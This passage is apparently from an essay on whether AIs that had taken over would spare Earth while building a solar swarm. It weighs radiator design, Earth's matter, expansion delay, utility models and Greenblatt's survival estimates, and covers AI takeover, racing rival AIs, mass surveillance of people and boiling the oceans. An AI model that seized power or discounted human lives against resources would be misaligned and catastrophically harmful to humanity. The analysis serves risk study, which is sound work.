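The crude figure for the light lost through Earth's window assumes a moving gap at Mercury's distance, with nobody collecting the stray light. If the swarm already lets some light escape, as one on random orbits does, its owners might give up no extra light, because they could let Earth's share come out of what already escapes.

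Limiting the waste heat that reaches Earth is potentially by far the largest sacrifice. An inner swarm that radiates evenly in all directions can capture only 3.4% of the Sun's light before it warms Earth by 3 K, so its owners would have to give up the other 97%, about two billion times the share in Yudkowsky's comparison. An outer swarm has a similar problem, since the partial one that Peters considered tolerable turns only 4% of the Sun's output into electricity.

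Better design almost eliminates the loss of light. Any collector, the Sun and Earth lie in a single plane, so a flat radiator in that plane is edge-on to both the Sun and Earth. At Mercury's distance, each square metre of collector would need about half a square metre of radiator at 633 K, if both faces had a clear view of space. Even at a heavy 10 kg per square metre, the radiators would use less than 4% of the rocky material outside Earth. The neighbours might want many of the radiators anyway to cool their solar cells. In a dense swarm, radiators would partly face each other, so they would need more area or higher temperatures, and nobody has published a full design.

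**Earth's matter.** Sparing Earth means leaving the planet's matter unused, and no swarm design can reduce that amount. The neighbours would not need it to collect sunlight, because the other rocky bodies hold far more matter than thin mirrors require. They would value it much more if they wanted to build as many computers as possible.

Earth's share of the material available to the swarm's builders shrinks as they reach other sources. The giant planets probably contain between 50 and 100 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, and the Sun contains more than 4,000. The biosphere is even less useful as fuel, since burning all of it would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in 50 microseconds.

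**Delay.** Neighbours who spared Earth could not let their first factories grow there without limit. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. Neither shows a calculation, but the guesses are plausible. An industry that doubled every year would take about six years to grow from today's energy use to 1,200 terawatts, which would use up the 1% margin for Earth's climate. The lowest-energy flight to Mercury takes about 105 days, so machines could be working there well before industry on Earth reached that limit. The delay would be longer if factories in space needed parts from Earth for many years.

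A year's delay would lose about the same share of sunlight as of reachable galaxies. The Sun will go on fusing hydrogen in its core for about 5.4 billion years, so a swarm finished a year late misses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The expansion of the universe would also put some galaxies out of reach of neighbours who planned to travel to them. A probe launched today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by one light year every year, so the reachable volume shrinks by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which is also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both results fit Greenblatt's estimate that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of all the resources an AI could ever reach.

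**The shade.** Neighbours with an inner swarm could avoid nearly all of this cost by letting some of their collectors do the shading.

Soares's worry about a rival AI raises a possible energy demand unrelated to climate, because the neighbours might insist on watching everyone on Earth. A reply under Soares's post argues that several AI guards per person would not use much more energy than the people. If the guards used ten times as much energy as the people, they would need 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. The surveillance might still be a much greater burden on the people than on the neighbours.

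### When a small share is a small price

Even after better design has reduced most of these items, a low share protects Earth only under certain kinds of preference. Suppose that the neighbours value every extra unit of resources equally, however many they already have. If R is everything they could have, c is the share a reserve costs and v is the amount they would pay to keep Earth alive, they spare it when

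v > cR.

For sunlight, cR is the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth intercepts. That amount stays the same whether the neighbours own one star or a billion, so their wealth doesn't affect the decision.

Earth is in more danger if sparing it delays the neighbours' expansion, because they would lose a share of everything they could ever reach. Armstrong and Sandberg counted about four billion galaxies within range of the fastest probes they considered, so a year's delay would put roughly one galaxy, with something like a hundred billion stars, out of reach. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes similarly objects that an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer an extra solar system full of computers to keeping the humans. Someone replied by asking whether people who met aliens would destroy them to use their planet for computers. Many people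 would refuse, whatever the gain, because the aliens already exist and don't want to die.

Other neighbours might care less about each new star as they acquired more. If every doubling of their resources were worth the same to them, their satisfaction would grow as the logarithm of R. They would then spare Earth when

v > −ln(1 − c) ≈ c,

with v now measured on the same logarithmic scale. Here a low share really does help. If c is a billionth, a preference only slightly stronger than a billionth is enough. But an AI with no interest in Earth has a v of zero, and it fails both tests however small c becomes. That is the case Yudkowsky describes.

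Greenblatt lists three situations in which a small amount of care would not be enough to protect Earth. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree on a truce. Or the AI might never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. The race is especially dangerous because a delay that would barely affect a lone civilisation could let rivals take the solar system. If rivals double their industry every year, one that pauses for a month falls about 6% behind. If they double it every month, it falls behind by half.

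An AI that cares slightly about humans might also provide for them in a way that takes fewer resources than preserving Earth. Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the option that takes the most, followed by keeping people alive in shelters, and then by copying their minds into computers, which takes perhaps a trillionth of resources. An AI that set aside only a small share for humanity could therefore boil the oceans and still keep people comfortable in shelters or computers.

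### What physics can settle

Some of these disagreements are about engineering. Better calculations could show how precisely a dense swarm can aim its heat, how much rock the radiators would take, and how soon factories could leave Earth. The results could change how much sunlight a reserve would require giving up, from nearly all of the Sun's output to less than a billionth of it. That would matter to neighbours who want to spare Earth but can give up only a limited amount of light.

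Whether those running the swarm would spare Earth, even if doing so took very little, depends on their motives. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. Allowing for situations in which a small motive is not enough, he estimates a chance of about 70% that one exists and suffices. A commenter who broadly accepts his reasoning puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. This disagreement is about motives, so more accurate physics would not narrow it.

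Disputes about the value of Earth's rock and the effect of delay are partly about physics and partly about the swarm's operators. We can calculate how much rock there is and how many months a detour to Mercury takes, but whether a month matters depends on how patient the operators are and whether they have rivals.
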